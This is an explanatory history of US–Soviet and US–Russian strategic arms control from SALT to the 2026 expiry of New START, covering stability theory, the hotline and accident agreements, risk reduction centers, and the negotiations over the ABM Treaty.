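# US–Soviet and US–Russian Strategic Arms Control, from SALT to the End of New START

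## What was being limited, and why two rivals would limit it

Strategic arms control was the attempt by the United States and the Soviet Union (Russia after 1991) to limit by agreement the nuclear weapons with which each could destroy the other. The first talks opened in November 1969 and led to two agreements in 1972. The last of the treaties that followed, New START (the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty), was signed in 2010 and expired on 5 February 2026. That left the two countries with no legally binding limits on the strategic weapons they deploy, as Liang reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026).

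The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, according to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative. How much the treaties contributed to that fall is disputed. People outside the nuclear field also read this history. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Gavin (2026) asks whether the United States and China can learn from how Washington and Moscow avoided nuclear war, as new technologies change US–Chinese competition.

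### Launchers, missiles and warheads

A strategic weapon is a nuclear weapon that can reach the rival's homeland from one's own territory, from a submarine or by heavy bomber. Land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles, or ICBMs, usually sit in hardened underground silos. The submarines that carry submarine-launched ballistic missiles, or SLBMs, are very hard to find. Heavy bombers take hours to arrive and their crews can turn back, but a bomber parked on a runway is an easy target. Partly for that reason, the Pentagon planned in 1966 to keep 43 percent of its strategic bombers on alert.

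A treaty on missiles might count launchers, missiles or warheads. A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle that fires the missile. A warhead is the nuclear explosive, and one missile may carry several. The number and size of the warheads a missile can carry depend on its throw-weight, which is the weight it can deliver.

Two Soviet missiles of the 1960s show why the choice of unit matters. In the 1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara described a small ICBM, the SS-11, with a payload of 1,000 to 2,000 pounds, and a much larger one, the SS-9, with a payload of 9,000 to 12,500 pounds. For his worst case, he assumed that an SS-9 might one day carry six separately aimed warheads of three megatons each (equal to three million tons of TNT), though he had seen no evidence of a Soviet program to build them. By launchers, the two missiles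 were equal, because each took up one silo. By warheads, an SS-9 might count for six single-warhead SS-11s, and by payload for anything from four and a half to twelve and a half.

### Surviving the first blow

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. A country has a second-strike capability if it can absorb such an attack and still retaliate with devastating force. American planners called their own second-strike capability "assured destruction", which McNamara defined as a clear ability to destroy Soviet or Chinese society even after a surprise attack.

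The force that would survive an attack is what matters for this purpose, and counting only that force can reverse an ordinary cost comparison. McNamara's memorandum put the ten-year cost of a thousand pounds of payload at $4.5 million on the Minuteman II, an American silo missile, and $14.2 million on the Polaris A-3, a submarine missile. A thousand pounds that worked reliably and had survived a heavy Soviet attack would cost $62 million on Minuteman and $31.8 million on Polaris. McNamara thought Soviet planners were making similar calculations. He wrote that they seemed to see the American force as a possible first-strike threat, just as the Americans saw the Soviet force, and he took the dispersal of SS-11s in hardened silos as a sign of that worry.

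Strategic stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis (crisis stability) or by building more arms (arms-race stability).

Crisis stability depends on how much a government could reduce its losses by striking first. Suppose it believes there is a probability *p* that its rival is about to attack. Let *S* be its loss if it is struck first, let *F* be its loss in a war that it starts itself, and count continued peace as no loss. The expected loss is *pS* from waiting and *F* from attacking, so attacking looks better once *p* is greater than *F/S*. If going first would halve the damage, the threshold is one half, and *p* might exceed that in a bad enough crisis. If the forces on both sides would survive an attack, *F* is nearly as large as *S*, and a government would have to be almost certain of being attacked before it made sense to go first. The rival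 can do the same calculation, and each side's fear increases the other's, so on this account two governments that both prefer peace can still end up at war.

In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis argues that early writers on arms control mostly overlooked what a government expects to happen if peace continues. A government that expects slow defeat in peacetime has less to lose by going to war, so it takes less to make it attack.

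Arms-race stability concerns the slower process. A state that cannot trust its rival assumes the worst about every new weapon and responds to it, which then alarms the rival. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe.

The goal of crisis stability leads to some odd conclusions. Each side should want the other's retaliatory forces to be hard to destroy, and therefore its own population to stay exposed. Jervis observes that the early arms control literature rarely went so far as to say that Americans would be safer if Soviet missiles were invulnerable. By the same reasoning, a very accurate missile is more worrying than one that can only hit cities, and a good defense against missiles looks like part of a first strike. That view of defenses became the main argument for the 1972 treaty on missile defenses.

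### What arms control was for

Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Morton Halperin, a political scientist, set out the purposes of arms control in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), a short book that circulated within the Kennedy administration within weeks of the inauguration. Larsen (2009), in *An Introduction to Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, lists their three aims: to make war less likely, to reduce the political and economic costs of preparing for it, and to limit its scope and violence if it occurred. These aims can conflict. A force that can survive a surprise attack may make war less likely but cost more, and limiting the damage of a war could weaken deterrence, which depends partly on the prospect of terrible damage. According to Larsen, most analysts put preventing war first.

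Arms control differed from disarmament, which aims at fewer weapons and eventually none. In his 1960 essay *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, Schelling argued that two enemies might sensibly negotiate for more arms, fewer arms or different arms, depending on which made a surprise attack less attractive. He conceded that the result could cost more than it saved. Many supporters of disarmament regarded him and Halperin as traitors to the cause.

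Schelling argued that rivals would cooperate because they shared some interests. Both sides lose if a false alarm starts a war, and both waste money on weapons that merely cancel each other out. He thought even governments that completely distrusted each other shared these interests, and that admitting the distrust might make agreement easier. He also expected practical difficulties. Someone has to judge whether a given weapon is stabilizing, experts will disagree, and a new invention can change the answer before negotiations end. Narrow agreements are harder still because a limit on one kind of weapon usually hurts one side more, while a larger package lets such biases offset each other.

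The theory only partly explains what governments did. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, notes that the missile technology race continued through the 1970s and 1980s, which is strange if the superpowers mainly wanted stability. He argues that they also used arms control to manage other dangers to their position, including the future of divided Germany and the spread of nuclear weapons. Washington had to reassure its allies too, and it often did so by improving its arsenal in ways that made the balance less stable. Gavin shows that Schelling himself was ambivalent about stability. In the summer of 1961 he advised President Kennedy that in a war over Berlin the United States should use nuclear weapons to raise the risk and so force the Soviets to bargain, advice that is hard to reconcile with stability.

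John Maurer offers a more useful way to read the treaties in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018). He starts from the fact that people disagree about what causes wars, and finds that each explanation leads to its own reason for limiting weapons:

- Those who blame arms industries and military establishments want *disarmament*, and value even a modest treaty as a step towards dismantling them.
- Those who blame weapons that reward attacking first want *stability*. They look for permanent limits on the dangerous kinds and are content to leave the others alone.
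- Those who blame aggressive states want *advantage*, meaning limits that bind the dangerous country more tightly than their own. They tend to see a treaty as a temporary tool.

Maurer suggests several reasons the last of these can still lead to an agreement, even though neither side wants to be at a disadvantage. The two sides may each gain something different. The naval treaty of 1922, for example, gave the United States a ten-to-six lead over Japan in battleships, while an American promise not to fortify bases in the western Pacific favored Japan nearer home. The two sides may also disagree about the future, with each expecting the treaty to work out in its favor. A leader in political trouble may accept poor terms to get an agreement, or one side may be fooled.

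Motives were similarly mixed within the Nixon administration. Gerard Smith, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, backed limits on missile defenses because he thought they would upset the balance. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird backed the limits because he expected American defenses to be better eventually and wanted to hold the Soviets back until Congress was willing to fund them. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, had both motives. In a May 1969 memorandum, he told Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". Supporters of each treaty seldom shared a single purpose, so it is risky to judge any of the treaties against one.

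### The balance in the late 1960s

The United States had stopped adding strategic missiles by 1967, when it had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 SLBMs, according to the State Department history *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. It worked instead on improving them, mainly by fitting each with several warheads.

The Soviet force grew fast, and for a time faster than Washington expected. A *National Intelligence Estimate* from about 1965, a joint judgment of the American intelligence agencies since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, put the number of operational Soviet ICBM launchers at 224. In 1966 McNamara raised the agencies' forecast and told Johnson to expect between 600 and 695 in 1968. A *National Intelligence Estimate* from October 1968 put the number at about 900 and predicted that the Soviets would pass the American total by 1970.

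Besides ICBMs, both countries had submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. McNamara projected that in 1968 the Soviet Union would have at most 148 submarine launchers and 155 heavy bombers, against 656 and 510 for the United States. The United States also had more warheads, but Soviet missiles had greater throw-weight. The Soviet Union's allies were nearby, while the United States had promised to defend countries across two oceans. There was no agreed way to weigh these differences against each other, so "equal" limits could mean several things.

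A freeze would have locked the Soviet Union into inferiority when it had 224 ICBM launchers, but by the time it had 900 and rising, it had reached rough equality and a freeze would protect its gains. The 1968 estimate gave this as one reason Soviet leaders were interested in talks. Another was money, since strategic weapons were taking about half of Soviet military spending. The agencies also thought Moscow was worried that the next round of American improvements could undo its progress.

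Neither government could have accepted limits it had no means of checking. Photographic satellites made counting possible. The National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified records, dates the first successful American series, CORONA, to 1960–1972, and GAMBIT, a series with sharper pictures, to 1963 onwards. President Johnson said of the satellites in 1967 that "they let me know how many missiles the enemy has", according to a file of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran them. By 1968 analysts were prepared to report that the Soviets had established no new ICBM complexes in the past year. They were confident because CORONA would have photographed any new complex, according to a CIA history cited in The Space Review, an online magazine.

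The satellites could even distinguish one type of silo from another. A 1970 memorandum, *CORONA Intelligence Value Statement for CIA Backup to the NRO Budget Book*, lists 215 new Soviet silos found in the year to March 1970: 48 for the SS-9, 138 for the SS-11 and 29 for the SS-13. Diplomats later used the term "national technical means" for the satellites, radars and listening posts that a state itself operates to check the other side's compliance.

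Photographs could show a silo, which is large and stays where it is, but not how many warheads were underneath its lid. Watching a test did not always show how a weapon was meant to work. In their 1968 estimate, the agencies acknowledged that they could not tell whether one Soviet system under test was meant to fly a low path to its target, go partway into orbit first, or do both. Launchers were therefore the natural thing to limit first, although they were an imperfect measure of destructive power.

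### The agreements

The table lists the main agreements. Most of the dates and ceilings come from the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group. "Delivery vehicles" are missiles or their launchers, plus heavy bombers. A counting rule assigns each weapon a set number of warheads or launchers, whatever it carries, so a treaty's total can differ from the real number. The INF Treaty covered shorter-range missiles, which don't count as strategic here, but its inspections became the model for those of START I.

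| Agreement | Signed | In force | Unit limited | Ceiling | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 26 May 1972 | 3 Oct 1972 | Missile-defense interceptors | 200 each, later 100 | US withdrew, June 2002 |
| Interim Agreement (SALT I) | 26 May 1972 | 3 Oct 1972 | ICBM and SLBM launchers | US: 1,054 ICBM, up to 710 SLBM; USSR: 1,618 ICBM, up to 950 SLBM | Expired 3 Oct 1977 |
| SALT II | 18 June 1979 | Never | Delivery vehicles | 2,250 each | US stopped observing its terms after May 1986 |
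| INF Treaty | 8 Dec 1987 | 1 June 1988 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Zero | US withdrew, 2 Aug 2019 |
| START I | 31 July 1991 | 5 Dec 1994 | Delivery vehicles; warheads under counting rules | 1,600; 6,000 | Expired 5 Dec 2009 |
| START II | 3 Jan 1993 | Never | Deployed warheads | 3,000–3,500; no ICBMs with several warheads | Lapsed after the US left the ABM Treaty, 2002 |
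| SORT (Moscow Treaty) | 24 May 2002 | 1 June 2003 | Deployed warheads | 1,700–2,200 | New START replaced it, 5 Feb 2011 |
| New START | 8 Apr 2010 | 5 Feb 2011 | Deployed warheads; deployed missiles and bombers; all launchers and bombers | 1,550; 700; 800 | Expired 5 Feb 2026 |

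## Hotlines and accident agreements, 1963–1988

The earliest agreements between Washington and Moscow about the danger of nuclear war addressed the risk that a government might misread an accident or a test launch and act on the mistake before anyone could correct it. They left both sides' weapons unchanged, but in the first-strike calculation, a timely message can still lower *p*, the probability a leader puts on being attacked.

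Ordinary diplomatic communication was too slow during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October, which proposed a way to end the crisis, took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy. Two days later Moscow announced on public radio that it would withdraw its missiles, because a broadcast was quicker than a cable. EBSCO's *Hotline Is Adopted Between the United States and the Soviet Union* cites these delays as the reason for the direct link that followed.

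Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, suggested a direct line in 1958, according to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017). The United States formally proposed one in April 1962 and the Soviet Union submitted a draft in June, but the talks stalled until the Cuban missile crisis showed the need for it. The two governments signed an agreement in June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August.

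### A text link

The hotline was a pair of teletype machines, which print typed messages sent over a wire. The original proposal was for a telephone. Simon and Simon explain that officials came to see speech itself as dangerous because it could lead to hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and mistranslation, while a written message gives both leaders time to think.

Hotline messages traveled by cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier was the backup, as Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* describes. A Danish bulldozer operator cut the cable near Copenhagen, and a Finnish farmer once plowed it up. Operators tested the machines by sending each other passages of literature, according to eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*.

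In 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite circuits to the hotline. The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America* reproduces a provision that kept the original circuits running until the satellite circuits worked and both sides agreed to drop the original ones. A 1984 agreement added fax machines so leaders could send maps and drawings. By then the link had two satellite circuits and one wire circuit, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Agreement Between the United States of America*. The link later gained email, chat and video.

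### The Six-Day War, June 1967

Historians know of eleven occasions during the Cold War when one side or the other used the hotline. Only for the first, the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbors, can scholars readily read the messages. (A former operator told an interviewer that Washington had already used the line in 1963 to report Kennedy's death, but the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the war calls the message of 5 June 1967 the first substantive one.)

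That message, from Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin, left Moscow at 7:47 a.m. Washington time and reached the American terminal in the Pentagon at 7:59, according to *The Liberty Incident*. McNamara had to have the line extended to the White House. President Johnson replied at 8:57, 70 minutes after Kosygin's message left Moscow, according to the LBJ Library's *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM*. By 10 June the two men had sent 19 messages, and the line had also carried one telegram between their foreign ministers.

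The hotline transmitted messages quickly, but the two governments took hours to send and answer them. On 6 June Kosygin called for a cease-fire and an Israeli withdrawal. Simon and Simon estimate that the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's ruling committee, had settled the contents about ten hours before the message went out. Johnson took another five hours to answer, and by the time his reply arrived the two countries' ambassadors were already negotiating at the United Nations in New York, where they agreed on a cease-fire resolution. Johnson already knew about the resolution when Kosygin told him of it over the hotline, 45 minutes after the Soviet ambassador had confirmed Moscow's approval.

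There is better evidence that the line mattered in another episode of the war. Soviet media were reporting that American aircraft had joined Israel's attack. American diplomats had complained to little effect, but when Johnson wrote to Kosygin that "you know where our carriers are", Moscow checked with its own ships in the Mediterranean, which confirmed the American account. The charge then disappeared from Soviet media. Kosygin never told Johnson about the inquiry, however, so American officials kept rebutting the accusation after Moscow had dropped it.

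On 8 June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin what had happened and that American aircraft were on their way to investigate. Kosygin first heard of the attack from this message, and he passed the information on to Egypt. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have mistaken the flights for an intervention, the kind of error the hotline was built to prevent, though nobody can show that they would have.

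Two days later, with Israeli troops advancing into Syria, Kosygin used the same line to warn that unless Israel stopped, the Soviet Union would take the actions it thought necessary, "including military". Six messages followed in little more than three hours. Johnson told Kosygin that Israel had accepted the cease-fire and did not intend to take Damascus, and made no threat in return. He asked Kosygin to press the Syrians, with whom the United States no longer had diplomatic relations. Kosygin replied that he had done so, and the fighting ended.

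Simon and Simon give most of the credit for this to level-headed American officials. They also point to a drawback of speed. A KGB officer had instructions to find out over lunch how Washington would react if the Soviets intervened, but the lunch took place too late to affect anything. If the exchange between the leaders had gone badly that morning, Moscow would have decided whether to intervene without that information.

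### Duties without ceilings, 1971–1973

The governments signed the satellite agreement and the Accidents Measures Agreement on 30 September 1971. Under the Accidents Measures Agreement, each side must maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of its nuclear weapons. It must tell the other at once about any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war, and must try to make the weapon involved harmless. It must also report unidentified objects on its warning systems, or interference with those systems, if they could create such a risk. Each side must give advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its territory toward the other.

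The agreement includes no inspections. Each government decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough and whether an incident is serious enough to report. Governments have a reason not to report the incidents that most need reporting, because those are also the most embarrassing.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with a more frequent danger. American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and their crews sometimes steered at the other side's ships or aimed guns at them. The agreement required commanders to keep clear of the other navy's formations, signal their intentions and stop staging mock attacks. It also barred pilots from performing aerobatics over ships. The two navies would meet every year to review complaints, which let officers settle them without involving politicians.

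American naval officials reported that dangerous encounters became much less common than in the late 1960s, but this comparison can't isolate the agreement's effect. Relations also improved in the same years, the number of encounters depends on how many ships are at sea and where, and each navy decided which encounters were serious enough to count.

The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, signed in June 1973, was the broadest and vaguest of the group. Both governments promised to avoid threatening or using force, against each other or anyone else, in ways that could endanger peace. They also agreed to consult urgently if a risk of nuclear conflict appeared. The text preserved the right of self-defense and all obligations to allies, so either side could interpret it to allow most of what it might want to do.

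The June agreement was tested four months later, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. The leaders used the hotline again during this war, according to Atomic Archive, but the most alarming message was a letter that the Soviet ambassador passed to Henry Kissinger on 24 October. In it, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned that if Washington would not join him in enforcing a cease-fire, he might have to consider acting alone. That night the United States raised the alert level of its forces around the world to DEFCON 3, a step above normal readiness, without telling Moscow first. The two sides did keep consulting, as they had promised in June, and the crisis passed within days. It is hard to give the agreement much credit for that, since both governments had just used the kind of pressure it was meant to rule out.

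### Risk reduction centers and launch notices, 1987–1988

New scares in 1983 revived interest in preventing accidental nuclear war. In September a Soviet warning system falsely reported five American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, chose not to escalate the alert. In November Soviet officials misread a NATO exercise as possible preparation for a nuclear strike. Earlier that year a group led by US Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had proposed permanent centers to watch for nuclear incidents and discuss nuclear doctrine, as Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) recount in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*. Warner had signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement as Secretary of the Navy.

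In September 1987, the two governments agreed to create the more modest Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet (now Russian) defense ministry, which exchange the notices required by other agreements. Some Americans suspected the Reagan administration of shrinking the plan to keep Congress out of the negotiations. CIA reports suggest instead that the American delegation proposed wider roles for the centers and the Soviets insisted on limiting them to nuclear matters. The American center began work on 1 April 1988 and received its first Soviet notification on 2 June, according to *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)*.

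The launch notification agreement followed on 31 May 1988. Each side must give the other at least 24 hours' notice of any ICBM or SLBM launch, with the planned date, launch area and area of impact. The 1971 rule had covered only launches beyond a country's own territory towards the other side.

Unlike the hotline, the centers allow a clerk to send a notice in an agreed format without asking a president. Staff test the line every two hours and can also send messages that no treaty requires. In 1973 the United States had gone to DEFCON 3 partly so that Moscow would notice. When it did so again on 11 September 2001, with the Pentagon's military link to Moscow down, Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the center to tell the Russians that the alert was "not directed at Russia".

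Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with a failure in January 1995. Norwegian scientists notified the Russian foreign ministry before launching a research rocket, but the notice never reached the officers who ran the warning system. President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a notice sent through the Russian center would have reached the right people. This is plausible because the center is in the defense ministry, though someone there would still have had to pass the notice on. Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge there is little public evidence that the centers have prevented escalation.

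### Have they outlasted the ceilings?

The clearest evidence that any of these measures still operates since New START expired in February 2026 is a Russian statement about launch notices. In August 2026, the United States and 40 other countries called on all states to announce missile and space launches at least 24 hours ahead. Russia's Foreign Ministry called the appeal legally baseless, but said it was not aimed at Russia because Russia already exchanges such notices with the United States, according to Life.ru's *МИД России назвал несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). This is one government's account, though the United States would know at once if it were false. The ministry cited bilateral arrangements and the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary international code on ballistic missiles, but did not name the 1988 agreement.

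The firmest evidence for the centers dates from November 2024, when Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Meduza's *Russia pre-notified Washington about missile strike on Dnipro* (2024) reports that an American official confirmed Washington had received a warning through the risk reduction channel. The Kremlin said that the notice went out automatically 30 minutes before launch, and that no agreement required it because the missile was of intermediate range, according to TASS's *Russia acted responsibly in warning US about Oreshnik missile launch, Kremlin says*. The centers presumably still carry the launch notices, since the 1988 agreement specifies them as the channel.

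The case is weaker for the other agreements. Those of 1971 and 1973 have no expiry date and the one on incidents at sea renews automatically, so they remain in force unless a party ends them. Their being in force is little evidence that either country acts on them. Simon and Simon described the leaders' hotline in 2017 as still a valued instrument, but that does not show how it has been used since February 2026.

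These measures probably survive mainly because keeping them requires little of either government. A launch notice removes no weapons and reveals little that satellites would not soon detect. Events in 2023 fit this explanation, as both governments committed to continuing launch notices after Russia suspended New START that February. The lack of an expiry date is only part of the reason, since the ABM and INF treaties had none either and the United States withdrew from both.

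Even modest measures were not always quick to negotiate, however. The hotline agreement was signed 14 months after the formal American proposal, and it took the Cuban missile crisis to bring it about. The agreement on Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers took almost two years after the 1985 summit authorized expert talks. The first SALT agreements took two and a half years, not much longer, although START I took nine.

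These measures also depend in part on the ceilings. The American center exchanged 2,073 New START notifications in 2022, about two-fifths of its exchanges with all partners that year, according to figures Gottemoeller and Zhukov obtained from its director. The centers may outlive the treaty, but much of the information about the two arsenals that they existed to exchange no longer passes through them.

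The usual objection to a hotline is that it helps only leaders who choose to answer, and the events of 1967 support this. Neither side used the line for more than three weeks as the crisis built up. On 28 May Johnson appealed to Kosygin through ordinary channels for parallel action and got no reply, and a faster connection would not have changed Kosygin's mind. The objection applies less to launch notices, which are sent whether or not the leaders are talking to each other. But a notice only gives warning of a launch, and Russia fired the Oreshnik at Dnipro half an hour after sending one.

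## The ABM Treaty and the case for limiting missile defenses, 1967–1974

The first strategic weapons that Washington and Moscow limited by treaty were defensive. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tracks incoming warheads by radar and fires interceptor missiles to destroy them. In the 1960s the interceptors also carried nuclear warheads. By late 1966 the Soviet Union was building an ABM system around Moscow, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought it could have 96 launchers by 1970 or 1971. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to start building a system called Nike-X, which would thinly cover the whole country and put extra interceptors around 25 cities. McNamara advised President Johnson not to defend cities against a Soviet attack and to seek talks with Moscow instead.

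### Why defenses could increase the threat

McNamara's reasoning began with second-strike capability. Soviet planners had to assume that the United States might attack first and that Nike-X would then face only the surviving Soviet missiles. If too few of those could get through to deter the United States, the Soviet Union would add missiles or warheads until enough could. The United States would then need a larger defense, and the cycle would repeat at a higher cost.

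McNamara estimated that without Nike-X, a Soviet first strike in 1976 would kill about 100 million Americans. A 25-city system would cost $9.9 billion to build and would cut deaths to 15 million if the Soviets did nothing. If they added 200 mobile missiles, deaths would rise to 90 million. A 50-city system would cost $19.4 billion and cut deaths to 10 million, but 650 more Soviet missiles would raise them to 75 million. In his companion memorandum on American forces, McNamara put the ten-year cost of the two Soviet responses at about $10 billion and $20 billion, roughly what the defenses would cost to build.

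Which side can better afford such a race depends on the cost of adding a warhead and the cost of stopping it. Suppose one more warhead costs *w*, one interceptor with its share of the radars costs *d*, and the defender fires *n* interceptors at each warhead. Adding a warhead is cheaper than stopping it when *w* is less than *n* × *d*. The defender usually needs more than one shot because interceptors miss. If each interceptor has an independent 70 percent chance of a hit, firing one per warhead lets 30 percent of warheads through, and firing three lets through just under 3 percent. The plan for Nike-Zeus, an earlier American system, called for three interceptors against each attacking missile.

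McNamara put the cost of the Soviet interceptor, the Galosh, at $15 million or more, including its share of the radars, so three would cost at least $45 million. By his figures, a Minuteman II with a 1,500-pound payload cost about $6.75 million over ten years, at $4.5 million per thousand pounds. By this rough calculation, adding a warhead was far cheaper than stopping one. However, missiles that could survive an attack and retaliate cost much more.

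| Missiles counted | One more warhead | Three interceptors | Cheaper side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Minuteman IIs, one warhead each | $6.75 million | $45 million | Offense, by nearly 7 to 1 |
| Only those that work and survive a heavy attack | $93 million | $45 million | Defense, by about 2 to 1 |
| The same survivors, with three warheads each | $31 million | $45 million | Offense, by about 1.5 to 1 |

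The last row leaves out the cost of the extra warheads, which makes offense look cheaper than it was. Even so, whether offense was cheaper than defense depended on how well the missiles could survive and how many warheads each could carry, so the common claim that it was always cheaper is too simple.

McNamara's own cost comparison was just as mixed. It depended on how many American deaths Moscow thought it had to threaten in order to deter Washington. If the number was 22 million, one Soviet dollar could offset four American dollars of defense. At 44 million the costs were equal, and at 66 million the Soviets would have to spend $1.67 for every American dollar. A State Department analysis from late 1966, published by the National Security Archive, noted that earlier studies had found that a defense would cost two to ten times as much as the means to overcome it, while the new study found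 the costs about equal. McNamara's case therefore depended less on cost than on his belief that Moscow was virtually certain to spend whatever it took to keep its deterrent.

American planning is some evidence that he was right about how governments behave. The State Department analysts wrote that Soviet missile defenses were the main influence on the design of American forces at the time. The Pentagon planned to go from about 1,400 missile warheads to more than 4,000 by 1972 without adding launchers. This was largely a response to missile defenses that might never exist, since the intelligence agencies disagreed about whether the more widespread of two new Soviet systems was meant to stop missiles or bombers.

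Defenses could also make a crisis more dangerous, because an imperfect defense works better against the few missiles left after one's own first strike than against a full attack. Without Nike-X, McNamara expected 100 million American deaths if the Soviets struck first and 80 million if the United States did, which makes *F/S* 0.8 in the earlier calculation. With the 50-city system and no Soviet response, he expected 10 million and 5 million deaths, so the threshold for attacking fell to 0.5. The 25-city system shows no such effect, since he expected 15 million deaths either way. McNamara warned that such estimates were very sensitive to small changes in the forces.

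### Kosygin's objection

Premier Alexei Kosygin was offended by the argument. In London in February 1967, he asked British ministers what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way", according to the National Security Archive's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967). He predicted that money saved on defenses would go into offensive weapons. In the same conversation, though, he said he fully understood that one side's defenses prompt the other to build new offensive systems.

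McNamara tried to persuade Kosygin in person on 23 June 1967, over lunch at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. According to Read's summary, *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, Kosygin blamed offensive weapons for the tension in the world, complained that the Americans took a "commercial approach", and said he would consider limits only on offense and defense together. Johnson and McNamara replied that they meant both. Johnson asked repeatedly when and where talks could begin, and Kosygin answered that Vietnam and the Middle East should come first.

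The lunch setting may not have helped McNamara make his case to Kosygin. An American diplomat in Moscow reported in an August 1967 letter, published by the National Security Archive, that the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, thought McNamara should have spoken to Kosygin privately. The lunch also ended before McNamara finished. Dobrynin indicated that the Soviet government had been debating the question at length, and the diplomat took him to mean that the military was resisting.

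Kosygin's complaint is both moral and practical. A government that chooses to leave its people exposed to attack is using them as hostages for its own good behavior. The threat of retaliation also cannot stop a missile launched by accident, and it may not restrain a reckless ruler. Seymour Weiss, a State Department official, made this last point in 1971 when he doubted that anyone could deter a "madman".

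McNamara's answer to the moral complaint was that city defenses would not leave people safe, because the Soviets would restore their ability to do the same damage. This is persuasive but incomplete. By his own estimates, the 50-city system would still have saved 25 million lives after the Soviets responded, and it is odd that he said this would not meaningfully reduce the damage. But he was assuming that the system would work well, and nobody could test it against a large attack. Decoys might fool the radars, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere might blind them. The Soviets could also have added more than 650 missiles.

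McNamara conceded much of the practical complaint and recommended building a light system. He thought one costing about $4 billion could reduce American deaths from an attack by 25 Chinese missiles from five million to none, and would protect well against accidents. But keeping the system light would be difficult. He expected that once a defense against the Soviet Union was under way, cities left out would demand protection too, raising the cost to about $40 billion over ten years. A rival that saw the first radars going up could not know how large the system would become.

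### Safeguard and the capital-only offer

President Nixon took office in 1969 wanting a missile defense. In March his administration proposed Safeguard, a system of 12 sites meant to intercept missiles from an accidental launch or a small Chinese attack, and to protect some American missile fields. Many in Congress thought it would intensify the arms race or would not work. That August the Senate split 50–50 on funding the first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in its favor.

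Henry Kissinger did not at first share the reasoning that later justified the treaty. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr 2001) includes a declassified memorandum of 23 May 1969 in which he told Nixon that a ban on ABM systems was "probably not in our interest". A ban would make it easier for the Soviet Union to retaliate after an American first strike. Under Schelling's theory of stability, this was a reason to adopt a ban, but Kissinger opposed one because he suspected that the size of that retaliation would affect a president's resolve in a crisis.

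When the strategic arms talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969, the Soviet delegation described missile defenses as destabilizing. The following April the Americans offered a choice of limits, one of which would have let each country defend only its capital. Moscow already had such a defense, while Congress had approved sites at two missile fields and none at Washington. The Soviet delegates showed interest at once. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird worried that if their answer leaked, Congress would see no reason to pay for more of Safeguard.

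Historians disagree about why Washington made an offer that suited it so badly. Burr thinks Nixon and Kissinger may have expected a refusal, which would have strengthened their case in Congress. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Laird and his deputy, David Packard, no longer expected Congress to fund all 12 sites soon, so a low limit on both sides appealed to them. Kissinger claimed not to know the reason. "I often make mistakes but usually I know why afterward," he told one of the negotiators in August 1971.

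The administration spent the next two years trying to back out of its own proposal. In March 1971 it asked for four sites at American missile fields against one at Moscow, which the Soviets thought absurd. It reduced the American number to three that summer, and then to two. The military case for the sites was weak. Two of Kissinger's aides reported in January 1971 that, against the worst threat expected in 1979, only about ten more Minuteman missiles would survive with four Safeguard sites than with no defense. Kissinger admitted privately that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites". He wanted to keep asking for them because the administration had requested the money from Congress and because they put pressure on Moscow.

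By then the two governments had also switched positions on Kosygin's demand that offense and defense be dealt with together. In December 1970 Moscow formally proposed an agreement on ABM systems alone. Garrity and Mahan point out in *Nixon and Arms Control* that this would have let the Soviet missile program continue. Nixon insisted on linking offense and defense, and in May 1971 the governments agreed to negotiate an ABM treaty alongside a freeze on some offensive missiles.

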